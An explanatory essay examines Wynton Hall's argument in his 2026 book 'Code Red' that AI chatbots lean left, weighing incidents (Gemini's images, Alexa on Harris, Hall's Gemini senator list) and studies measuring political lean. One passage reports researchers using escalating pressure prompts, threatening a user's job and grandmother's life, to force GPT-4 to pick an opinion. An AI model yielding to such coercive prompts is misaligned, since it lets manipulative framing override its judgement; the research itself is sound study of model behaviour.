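# Wynton Hall's argument that AI chatbots have a left-wing bias

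## Who Wynton Hall is and what he argues

Wynton Hall is an American conservative writer and the social media director of Breitbart News, a right-wing news website. In his book *Code Red: The Left, the Right, China, and the Race to Control AI* (2026), and in related interviews and articles, he argues that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have a left-wing bias. He attributes this to how companies build the chatbots and to the politics of the people who build them, and he wants conservatives to treat the matter as a contest for power. Hall draws on research into chatbots' political lean, meaning a consistent tendency of their answers to favour one side's positions, arguments or politicians, whatever the cause. Researchers had been measuring this for about three years before the book came out. The companies say they aim for neutrality. The dispute has also reached government purchasing.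 In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

### Hall and his book

Hall's background is in political communication, not computing. He is a former visiting fellow of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. Its page on him lists *The Right Words* (2007), about Republican speeches; a collection of conservative speeches that he edited with the writer Peter Schweizer; and a book with Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary. According to *Breitbart's Managing Editor Used The Site To Promote His PR Clients*, an article by the progressive watchdog group Media Matters, Hall began writing for Breitbart in 2011 and became its managing editor in 2013. Media Matters accused him of using the site to promote a client of his own communications firm and the Government Accountability Institute, a conservative nonprofit associated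 with Schweizer that employed him at the same time. Hall is now a distinguished fellow at the institute. According to the author's biography for his book *Code Red*, he has written or collaborated on twenty-seven books.

Broadside Books, a conservative imprint of HarperCollins, published *Code Red* on 17 March 2026. The opening chapter, "Wired for Woke: AI's Hidden Persuasion", is about bias. The 320-page book also covers jobs, schools, "AI girlfriends", religion and the rivalry with China, and Hall calls it "a politics book about AI, not an AI book about politics". On publication day, in *AI "Code Red"* (2026), an episode of the conservative podcast The Truth with Lisa Boothe, Hall said that the book has over 850 endnotes on 80 pages. So he means it as a documented case, though the number of endnotes doesn't establish whether the works cited support him.

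Almost all the public response has come from endorsers and friendly interviewers. The publisher quotes praise from Schweizer, the journalist Michael Shellenberger, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was one of the Republicans on a list of hate-speech offenders that Hall had obtained from Gemini. No independent review of the book has turned up. The closest is a blog post, Ethics Alarms' *AI Partisan Bias, Pundit Partisan Bias, and the Impossibility of Getting Straight* (2026), which mocks Breitbart for promoting a staff member's book and calls the question that produced the Gemini list "a set-up". The post nevertheless concludes that AI reflects the biases of institutions that the left has captured, and probably will until someone reforms those institutions.

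### How a chatbot is made

Hall's explanation depends on the stage of development at which a chatbot picks up a political lean. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in text from websites, books and other collections. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuations slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, many facts, and the habits of the writing it was trained on. If most of the text on a disputed subject takes one side, the model becomes more likely to use that side's wording and framing, even if nobody intends it.

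Pre-training produces a base model. Developers have some control over it because they choose and filter the text, but they probably can't control it finely. Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025), in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, discussed whether a company could build a particular politics into a base model or remove it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who stressed that he is not a machine learning engineer, thought this would be very hard with so much text, and harder the more specific the outcome a company wants.

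A base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers in the style its developer wants. One important method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Typically the developer then trains a second model to predict those preferences, and adjusts the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers higher. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released a well-known set of such ratings, the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Developers had used it to train more than 200 models by the time of *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset. In the definitions the audit gives, helpfulness is the capacity to perform a task or answer a question, while harmlessness is much looser and covers "a range of considerations".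 This is one obvious place for politics to get in, because whether a blunt answer about immigration or gender counts as harmful will depend on who rates it and what instructions they have.

Finally, the company adds safety layers, which are rules, filters or hidden instructions that block or alter some requests and answers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk includes moderation rules and "do-not-answer" lists among them. The hidden instructions are usually in a system prompt, a text that the developer attaches to whatever the user types. A company can rewrite this prompt without retraining the model, sometimes with drastic effects. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, said on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok in 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that Grok ended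 up calling itself "MechaHitler". Rozenshtein blamed a hidden instruction that pushed the other way for the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Gemini drew in 2024.

### The argument in five steps

Hall doesn't number his argument, but it goes roughly like this.

1. Chatbots' answers lean left. This is a factual claim, and one that researchers can test. Hall told The Truth with Lisa Boothe that peer-reviewed research concedes it, even research that itself "skews left", and that it "is not even a question". He adds incidents, such as Amazon's Alexa giving reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

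2. The lean comes from the training data, from RLHF, and from safety layers and moderation filters. This is also a factual claim, but about causes, and outsiders have more trouble testing it because they can rarely inspect the data or the rating instructions. Hall says most about the data. He names Wikipedia, Reddit, academic writing and Common Crawl (a very large public archive of web pages), says that such material skews left, and sums up with "garbage in, garbage out". He also objects to the deals under which AI companies pay news publishers for their archives, which in his account go to left-of-centre outlets.

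3. The data, the ratings and the rules reflect the politics of the people who build the systems. Here Hall mixes fact with motive. Whom technology workers give money to, and who sits on a trust-and-safety team (the staff who write and enforce a company's rules on harmful or prohibited content), are matters of record, at least in principle. In Fox News' *Google admits role in Biden censorship push*, though, he said that the donations "underscore their ideological aims", and that is a claim about what people intend.

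4. Users take a single confident answer as neutral. A search engine returns a page of competing links, and a chatbot returns one fluent reply. Hall worries most about the young, who may have neither a settled political outlook nor enough history to notice a mistake. The claim is factual again, though it really contains two: that people trust the answers, and that the answers then move their opinions.

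5. AI is therefore political power, and conservatives must act. This is a political judgment with a forecast inside it, namely that the winner of what Hall calls "the AI fairness battle" will shape the attitudes of future generations. A reader could grant everything before it and still want the government to stay out.

The weak point in Hall's argument is the link between the causes of the lean and the motives of the builders. When Hall attributes the lean to Wikipedia and Reddit, he is describing a by-product of the training data. A company staffed entirely by conservatives would get the same lean if it trained on the same web pages and did nothing to correct for them. The publisher of *Code Red*, however, describes Big Tech as "quietly hard-coding left-wing ideology into the algorithms", which would be deliberate. Both could be true at different stages, for example if pre-training produced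 a lean unintentionally and developers added to it through the safety rules. But evidence that the training data causes a lean doesn't show that anyone intended it, and a list of donations indicates how employees vote, not what they did to the model. In the title of his interview with Hall, *Anti-Religious "Effective Altruism" Behind AI's Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias*, Shellenberger blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good and has followers in the AI industry. That would be a much narrower explanation than the general politics of Silicon Valley, and it would need its own evidence.

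Hall's job helps explain why he is quick to see chatbot bias as deliberate. He watched Breitbart's traffic from social networks during the Biden years, a period he describes as one of blacklisting, demonetisation and suppression by platforms under government pressure. He sees chatbots as a continuation of this. In a book extract printed by Fox News, he writes that Big Tech first controlled "which voices soar and sink across social networks" and that AI has put this control "on steroids". In an interview with the radio programme Chicago's Morning Answer, summarised in *AI Race Is a Multifront War*, he linked AI bias to groups such as the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk and which he accuses of steering advertisers away from the right. That history may justify suspicion, but it doesn't establish how anyone trained a particular model.

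The companies say they work against bias. A Google spokesperson told Fox News that Gemini's answers "aren't always perfect" but that surveys put it among the least biased models. Shellenberger quotes Anthropic's figure of 94% for the "even-handedness" of one Claude model, and OpenAI's statement that its newest models had reduced political bias by 30%. These are the companies' own measurements and deserve the same caution as Hall's. OpenAI's figure implies that its earlier models had some political bias, but doesn't show in which direction.

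### What Hall wants done

Hall proposes that AI companies disclose their training data and that the government end contracts with vendors whose systems show political bias. He also proposes that parents vet AI tutors before their children use them, and that conservatives use customised versions of open-source models, which anyone can download and train further.

The advice to parents goes with Hall's example from education, Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy introduced in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4. The example suits his argument because pupils are among the people least likely to spot a slanted answer, and a tutor that runs on a general-purpose LLM starts with whatever lean the LLM has. But Khan Academy adds its own instructions, which could change that lean, and most tutoring, such as teaching fractions, involves little politics. To find out whether Khanmigo is slanted,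 a parent would have to test the tutor itself on subjects where a slant could matter.

Open-source models would address some of his causes better than others. Whoever downloads one can redo the post-training and write new safety rules, but the pre-training has already happened, so later training can only push against a lean that came from Wikipedia or Reddit. Hall also rules out one prominent supplier of such models. He tells people not to use the Chinese company DeepSeek's, because of what its app collects about users and because it shuts down questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. (The first objection applies to the app, and much less to a copy running on one's own computer.)

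Hall conceded on Chicago's Morning Answer that a private company has every right to build a biased product, and he isn't asking for a general ban on biased chatbots. He complains that Google takes billions of dollars in federal contracts while its product gives skewed research to people who may not recognise it as skewed. In Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over a $200 million contract, the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hall said no vendor's terms of service should override the commander-in-chief.

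Part of what he asks for was already policy when the book appeared. The order Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the LLMs that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its preamble attacks diversity, equity and inclusion programmes at length, but, as Frazier and colleagues pointed out, its definitions section defines neither those programmes nor "woke". The order allows exceptions for technical feasibility and national security, and a vendor can easily meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance for agencies, and the office issued it in December 2025. It is unclear how strictly agencies were applying it by late 2026.

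The order does little to address the causes of bias that Hall identifies. He puts much of the blame on training data, but a company can comply by publishing a system prompt, which would reveal an instruction like the one behind Gemini's soldiers but not what the model was trained on. The order also covers only the models that the government buys. Rozenshtein gave the example of OpenAI selling a "Woke GPT" to the public and a different model to the government. Hall wants the government to stop buying from vendors whose systems show bias, and his evidence comes from products that the public uses, so his remedy would apparently make a company's government contracts depend on its public chatbots' output.

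That would be a bigger step legally as well. The government may favor one viewpoint over another when it buys things for its own use. Rozenshtein cited *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let it fund family-planning services on condition that they not counsel patients about abortion. No company has a right to a federal contract, but the government may not violate a company's freedom of speech when awarding one. Rozenshtein thought the order fairly safe on this point because he expected it to have little effect on how models talk to the general public, which Hall's version would aim to change.

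## Four incidents: Gemini's images, Alexa, a list of senators and ChatGPT's link warnings

Hall leads with incidents more than with studies. *Code Red* opens with a story about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and he launched the book with his own test of Gemini. An incident shows that a product gave a certain answer at least once. Hall's argument also depends on why it gave that answer, because he blames particular causes and people, and finding that out takes more work.

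### Gemini's images

In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app generate images of people. The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post in which a user had asked Gemini to portray one of America's founding fathers. Gemini drew four men in colonial dress: one was Black, one was Asian, one was Native American and wore a headdress, and the fourth also had dark skin. Gemini also produced images of nonwhite people in uniform when users asked for German soldiers of the 1940s, and it refused some users who asked for images of white people. Google switched off the feature on 22 February.

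Some of the complaints were weaker than others. The same post included complaints about a Black pope and a nonwhite Viking, but several Black cardinals were contenders for the papacy, and archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Gemini also didn't replace white people in every image. Shortly before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked it for pictures of an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among others, and got white people.

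A day after the shutdown, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), in which Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which would explain the refusals.

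Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) proposed that the app changed the user's request before the image model received it. It would have gone roughly like this:

1. A user types a short request, such as "make a painting of the founding fathers".
2. A language model expands it into a longer description, because a few words leave most of the picture open.
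3. A standing instruction makes the language model add terms for racial and gender diversity, such as "South Asian" or "non-binary".
4. The image model draws what the longer description asks for. The user sees the pictures but not the added words.

An instruction like this works well enough for images of people walking a dog, but it produces inaccurate images of the founding fathers unless it includes an exception for historical subjects.

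The evidence that Google inserted such terms is good but indirect. OpenAI had used the same technique on its image generator DALL-E since July 2022, and a user on X claimed to have obtained a description of Google's version from Gemini. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a manual for developers, confirms that later versions of Google's image model use a language model to expand short requests by default, although the stated purpose is to produce better pictures. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested another possibility to The Washington Post, that Gemini might have generated, say, ten images and shown only the four with the darkest skin tones. Google would have applied either method after training the image model.

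That matters for Hall's account of causes, because the training data pushed the other way. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E and could read the descriptions it expanded their prompts into. It turned "a group of rich people" into "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but its description for "rich people" didn't mention diversity. When they asked for "a successful person" twenty times, the descriptions specified no race, sex or age, and all twenty pictures showed what looked like a young white man. Google was trying to correct stereotypes of this kind. The Gemini images therefore support Hall's argument about safety layers, where a company's values can enter directly, but not his claim that the data itself leans left.

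The incidents also give Hall some evidence about the people who build chatbots. Google deliberately added diversity to Gemini's images, even if nobody wanted Black Nazis. In *Google races to find a solution*, Allyn (2024) interviewed two former Google engineers for the broadcaster NPR. Yash Sheth said that Google tests its products on employees "in the same bubble". Deedy Das recalled product managers pursuing a "narrow view of diversity" that covered only race and sexuality. Google had blocked requests for Nazis but not for a "1940s German soldier", which suggests that the testers had thought hard about one kind of offence and hardly at all about the other. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also blamed poor testing. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he also said the company didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases" and that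 this wasn't intentional. His admission concerned text as well as images.

Hall says the affair cost Google $90 billion in market value. That figure is about right. FOX Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* used Dow Jones data to put the fall at $96.9 billion, or 5.4%, in the days after the shutdown. The Nasdaq Composite index fell only 0.6% over the same days, so a general market decline explains little of Google's loss. But the fall doesn't show why investors sold. They may have disliked the politics or concluded that Google was falling behind in AI.

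### Alexa on Trump and Harris

On 3 September 2024 a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, "Why should I vote for Donald Trump?" Alexa replied that it could not "provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate". When she asked the same about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and praised her for breaking gender barriers. Other users appeared to get the same result.

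Amazon's account comes from FOX Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, which relied on a source familiar with the company's briefing of House Judiciary Committee staff. Amazon employees had written manual overrides, which are fixed replies to certain questions, for Trump and Joe Biden, but not for Harris, who had entered the race only on 21 July. Between 21 July and 2 September, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Harris only 225 times, compared with 14,000 times for Trump. Amazon added an override for Harris within two hours of the video appearing, and apologised at the briefing.

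The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) cited internal documents that traced the Harris answer to Info LLM, a component Amazon had added late in 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. This is consistent with Amazon's account. Presumably the LLM would have given reasons to vote for any candidate, and the overrides stopped it for Trump and Biden. If so, the video compares an LLM's answer about Harris with a prewritten reply about Trump, and doesn't show what the LLM would have written about Trump. Amazon's account also implies that Alexa would have refused to promote Biden, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to help Democrats.

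Another viral post showed Alexa giving "several reasons" not to vote for Trump, so the override evidently missed that wording. The post would indicate a lean only if it also showed Alexa's answer to the same question about Harris. Alexa has also made election errors in Trump's favor. In October 2023 it repeatedly told users that the 2020 election had been "stolen". The slant didn't appear on every device, either. FOX Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* reports that an Echo Show gave useless answers to both questions.

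Steven Cheung, Trump's spokesman, doubted that Amazon would have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out. He may be right. A workforce that mostly votes one way could be slower to notice mistakes that favour its own side, so its politics could affect a product without anyone intending it. But the incident doesn't demonstrate that either, because there were only about five Harris queries a day, which gave Amazon's staff little to notice.

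### ChatGPT's Trump poem and link warnings

Hall's ChatGPT example is older. In early 2023, users reported that the chatbot would write a poem about President Biden but not about Trump. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute Brookings, confirmed this in mid-April. When asked again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem. The commentary also reports that when ChatGPT was asked whether each man was a good president, it began both answers by professing neutrality, but mentioned "notable accomplishments" only for Biden.

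This is better evidence of a lean than the Alexa video, because the requests differed only in the name and an outside group repeated the result. But it is dated, because the refusal had gone within weeks, almost three years before *Code Red* came out. Either OpenAI had fixed it or ChatGPT's answers vary.

ChatGPT's link warnings came too late to be included in the book. WinRed is the main online fundraising platform for Republicans, and ActBlue is its Democratic counterpart. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), a 21 March entry in a database of AI incidents, records that ChatGPT marked WinRed links as potentially unsafe but not similar ActBlue links. OpenAI called this a technical glitch and said that one ActBlue link had also triggered the warning, which doesn't quite match the entry.

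One flagged ActBlue link would show that the warning wasn't only for Republicans, but it wouldn't show equal treatment. That would require knowing how many links of each kind ChatGPT had displayed and what share it flagged. The warning may also come from a separate security check rather than from the model that writes the answers, in which case it isn't evidence that Wikipedia, Reddit or the people who rate answers biased the model. It could still cost a campaign money, so Republicans had reason to complain whatever the cause.

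### Hall's list of senators

For his own test, in March 2026, Hall used Gemini's "deep research" function, which searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report. Published accounts differ on how he worded his request. Fox News, which reviewed a screen recording, reports that he asked for senators "who have made statements that violate its hate speech policies". Chicago's Morning Answer says he asked Gemini to go through the sitting senators and judge whether anything they had said in public broke the policy. The first wording presupposes that there are violators, and a chatbot trained to be helpful will tend to supply some, whereas the second at least allows the answer "none".

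Gemini returned a 3,400-word document that named seven Republican senators as violators and no Democrats. Hall points out that it also wrongly listed JD Vance and Marco Rubio as current senators. Both had left the Senate in January 2025, Vance to become vice president and Rubio secretary of state. Gemini's sources included Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch, the Southern Poverty Law Center (a civil rights group that tracks what it considers hate groups) and GLAAD (an LGBT advocacy organisation).

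Hall's best evidence is in the individual entries. Gemini listed Tom Cotton of Arkansas for cosponsoring legislation "to exclude transgender students from sports". Cosponsoring a bill isn't a statement in the ordinary sense, and legislatures debate and vote on who may play in girls' sports. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the list partly for using "woke" as a slur. If positions like these count as hate speech, so does much of the Republican platform, and Hall is right to object. The choice of sources probably contributed, because advocacy groups that campaign for transgender rights publish a lot about their opponents, who are mostly Republicans. But this is a bias in what Gemini searched for and relied on that day, not a lean in its training data.

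Gemini also applied an odd standard for the task. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set out what Gemini should avoid producing, and its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids people from using Google's AI to generate or distribute hate speech. Neither was written to govern politicians' speeches, so Gemini had to stretch a company rule to cover them. A more careful system would have pointed this out.

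Google told Fox News that it designs Gemini "to offer a range of views when asked for its opinion", and made the general remarks about imperfect answers and favourable surveys. It didn't dispute the list or explain why only Republicans were on it. The answer Hall got didn't offer a range of views, and a good average in broader tests wouldn't make it any better.

Hall infers too much from this result. Chicago's Morning Answer calls the exercise a study, but it was one prompt with one reported run. Chatbots don't return the same result each time, which *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (Axios, 2024) noted when explaining why Google finds Gemini hard to control. The screen recording is good evidence that Gemini produced this list, but someone would have to repeat the request, perhaps twenty times, to learn whether it usually does.

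Hall also had no Democratic statements to compare. Fox News cited the Democrats Dan Goldman, who said in 2023 that Trump had to be "eliminated" and then apologised, and Jolanda Jones, who made a throat-slashing gesture on CNN. These examples don't provide the missing comparison. Neither person is a senator, and both examples involve violent language about opponents, whereas hate speech policies usually concern attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion.

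Could the seven names be a coincidence? Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If Gemini had picked seven senators at random, the chance of getting only Republicans would have been

53/100 × 52/99 × 51/98 × 50/97 × 49/96 × 48/95 × 47/94 ≈ 0.0096,

or about 1%. (The radio station's summary doesn't make clear whether Vance and Rubio are two of the seven. If they are, five sitting senators remain and the chance is about 4%.) So chance is a poor explanation. Something connected with party produced the list.

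That something could be bias in Gemini or a real difference between the parties, and Hall's list fits both equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans made nine in ten of the statements that break the policy, and that Gemini applied the policy fairly. All seven names would then be Republican about 48% of the time (0.9 to the power of 7). The chance would be the same if both parties had broken the policy equally often but Gemini was nine times as likely to flag a Republican.

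A matched-prompt test could separate them. A researcher gives a model the same request twice, changing only the political side, and compares the answers. For example, they might collect 200 real statements by politicians, remove the names and any clues to party, and ask Gemini whether each one violates a hate speech policy included in the prompt. They would submit each statement in two separate chats, attributing it to a Republican senator in one and a Democrat in the other. The table gives two possible outcomes, and all its numbers are invented.

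| Gemini's verdict on the statement | If party makes little difference | If Gemini is harder on Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Violation under both labels | 56 | 26 |
| Violation only with the Republican label | 4 | 34 |
| Violation only with the Democratic label | 2 | 4 |
| No violation under either label | 138 | 136 |

Only the statements whose verdict changes with the label are evidence about bias. The middle column has six, split four to two, which could easily be chance. The right-hand column has 38, split 34 to 4. If the label made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a million tries. Republicans saying worse things can't explain it, because the words are identical.

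Swapping party labels would miss the kind of bias that the Cotton entry suggests, though. If Gemini treats any bill to keep transgender students out of sports as hate speech, it will flag the bill under either party's name and pass the test, even though the rule affects Republicans almost exclusively. To detect that, the researcher would need a second set of pairs with mirrored content, such as equally harsh remarks about evangelical Christians and about Muslims. People from both parties would have to agree beforehand that the two halves of each pair were equally harsh, which is likely to be the hardest part. The researcher would also need to test the deep research function by requesting the same report on individual senators from each party and comparing which sources Gemini consulted.

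## The studies Hall cites and how political lean is measured

Most of Hall's incidents are single answers, but his first claim is about a consistent tendency, which he supports with academic research. His two main sources date from 2023 and early 2024. Both used forced-choice questionnaires, which make a model pick from fixed answers such as "agree" or "disagree", and both found that chatbots lean left. Most later research also finds a left lean, but its size is much less certain, and so is whether it appears in answers to the questions people actually ask.

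### Two questionnaire studies

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, an article in the journal Public Choice, used the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. The researchers didn't want to depend on the quiz's own scoring, so they compared ChatGPT with itself:

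1. ChatGPT answers the 62 questions without any instruction about whom to speak for.
2. It also answers them as an average Democrat and as an average Republican.
3. The researchers repeat this 100 times, shuffling the questions, and average the answers to each question on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).
4. They fit a straight line to the 62 pairs of averages: default answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan answer + error.

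The correlation between ChatGPT's default answers and those it gives as a partisan is close to 1 if the two rise and fall together from question to question, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12 for the Republican, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The default answers also correlated at 0.97 with those ChatGPT gave as a supporter of Lula in Brazil, and at 0.98 with those it gave as a Labour supporter in Britain. On 62 questions without political content, the default answers matched those it gave as a Democrat and as a Republican about equally well, as they should.

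The correlation of 0.96 indicates which side ChatGPT took, but not how far left it was. The correlation with a "radical" Democrat was almost as high, at about 0.94.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, ten times each. He sent every question in a fresh chat, varied the neutral wording around it, and had another model match each reply to one of the permitted answers. The average chatbot scored left of centre on nearly every test. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to +10, the averages were −3.7 on the economic axis, where negative scores mean left-wing, and −4.2 on the social axis, where they mean libertarian. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of the chatbots as centrist for reasons Rozado couldn't explain.

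Rozado also tested five base models, which have been through pre-training only. They scored close to the centre, but he called the result inconclusive because their scores looked much like those from random answers, which also fall near the centre. The result therefore doesn't establish that the lean arrives in post-training. The base models gave unusable replies 42% of the time. Even when a reply looked usable, the automatic matching agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chatbots. His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), added three methods that don't use questionnaires, and all three showed a very mild left lean in base models.

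Hall has also said that Gemini Advanced was the farthest left of the chatbots. This isn't one of Rozado's results, because he tested a different Gemini model. The remark probably comes from a New York Times essay about his study. *How Chatbots became Political* (Mowshowitz, 2024) says that Gemini Advanced, which came out after Rozado's paper, "appears to be farthest to the left" but presumably overshot what its creators intended, which doesn't support an argument that the bias is deliberate. Rozado also warned against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models. He thought the lean might be an unintended by-product of the instructions given to raters or of prevailing cultural norms.

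### What a forced answer measures

The Public Choice study has a problem that Rozado's doesn't, because it tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* The University of East Anglia described the model as "version 3.5", and it did belong to the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, but the two behaved differently. When Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 propositions to ChatGPT, it declined to give an opinion on 52 when running GPT-4 and on 33 when running GPT-3.5, whereas text-davinci-003 had never declined.

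The prompt was probably a bigger problem than the model. It asked for the model's own choice, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's. AI as Normal Technology reports a test by Colin Fraser, who swapped the two parties and found that the model now agreed with the Republican most of the time. If so, the 0.96 figure depends heavily on the prompt's layout. Repeating the test 100 times doesn't help, since the researchers shuffled the questions but not the parties. The study is therefore weak support for Hall, even though its conclusion about direction matches later work. The same researchers have since published a more qualified finding, that the degree and direction of ChatGPT's skew depend on the theme (Motoki et al., 2025).

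A broader objection to both of Hall's sources is that people don't send chatbots questionnaires. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had forced the model to choose an answer. When they gave ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. In a sample of 100 of these non-answers from all ten models, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't hold opinions, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 gave arguments for only one. The researchers also tried increasingly forceful prompts, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die, but GPT-4 still mostly declined to choose.

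Röttger and colleagues also showed that small changes in wording affect the results. GPT-3.5 scored much further left when they asked it to "state" its opinion than when they asked how it "perceives" a proposition. The gap was larger than that between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

Rozado replied that if the results were really arbitrary, they wouldn't keep leaning the same way across tests, models and repetitions. This is a fair point, since the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with reworded questions stayed in the left-libertarian quarter every time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with eight newer models, 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording and format. Most models averaged left-libertarian, but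 the exact score varied a lot with the set-up. Questionnaires can therefore show the direction of a lean fairly reliably, but they can't support a claim that one chatbot is twice as left-wing as another. They are also little guide to what a model writes when it isn't forced to choose an answer, as Rozado concedes in the 2025 follow-up.

### Open answers: the Washington Post test

One way around the problem is to ask ordinary political questions and let people judge the replies. Harrison (2025) reports for the Stanford Graduate School of Business that Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 such questions to 24 LLMs and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. (Andrew Hall is a political economist, not to be confused with Wynton Hall.) On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and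 both Democrats and Republicans perceived the bias. The result matters for Wynton Hall's case because it doesn't depend on conservatives' suspicions or on a quiz-writer's idea of the centre.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (The Washington Post, June 2026), Schaul put these researchers' questions to newer models. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words. Schaul then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table gives the share of each model's answers that contained only a left-leaning position. The model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

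| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Claude gave both sides in 57% of its answers. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

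The 30-word limit probably makes the models look more one-sided than they are in normal use, but it doesn't explain which side they take. Anthropic told Schaul that Claude usually has more room for context, and the original researchers had allowed longer answers. It is hard to put two sides of an argument about health care into 30 words, though Gemini did so more than nine times in ten. If brevity were the whole explanation, the one-sided answers should fall on both sides. GPT-5.5's split was 24 to one, if The Post used all 30 questions.

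The scoring is also open to argument. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many conservatives would also say no, so counting a no as left-leaning somewhat overstates the lean. The Decoder similarly objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Neither objection applies to the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against although most Americans support it.

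OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Schaul asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, but the tests used the developer programming interface, which can behave differently from the ChatGPT app. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since June.

Arya's result shows how much measured political lean depends on the method. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an earlier test of seven chatbots with Rozado's forced-choice prompts, in which Arya was the most conservative and scored at the far-right end of a Pew Research quiz. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. It may also have taught Arya to pick conservative options without changing much about how it writes. Grok's results were inconsistent even within the Brookings test. It had moved right on the Political Compass, but the Pew quiz classed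 it as an "establishment liberal".

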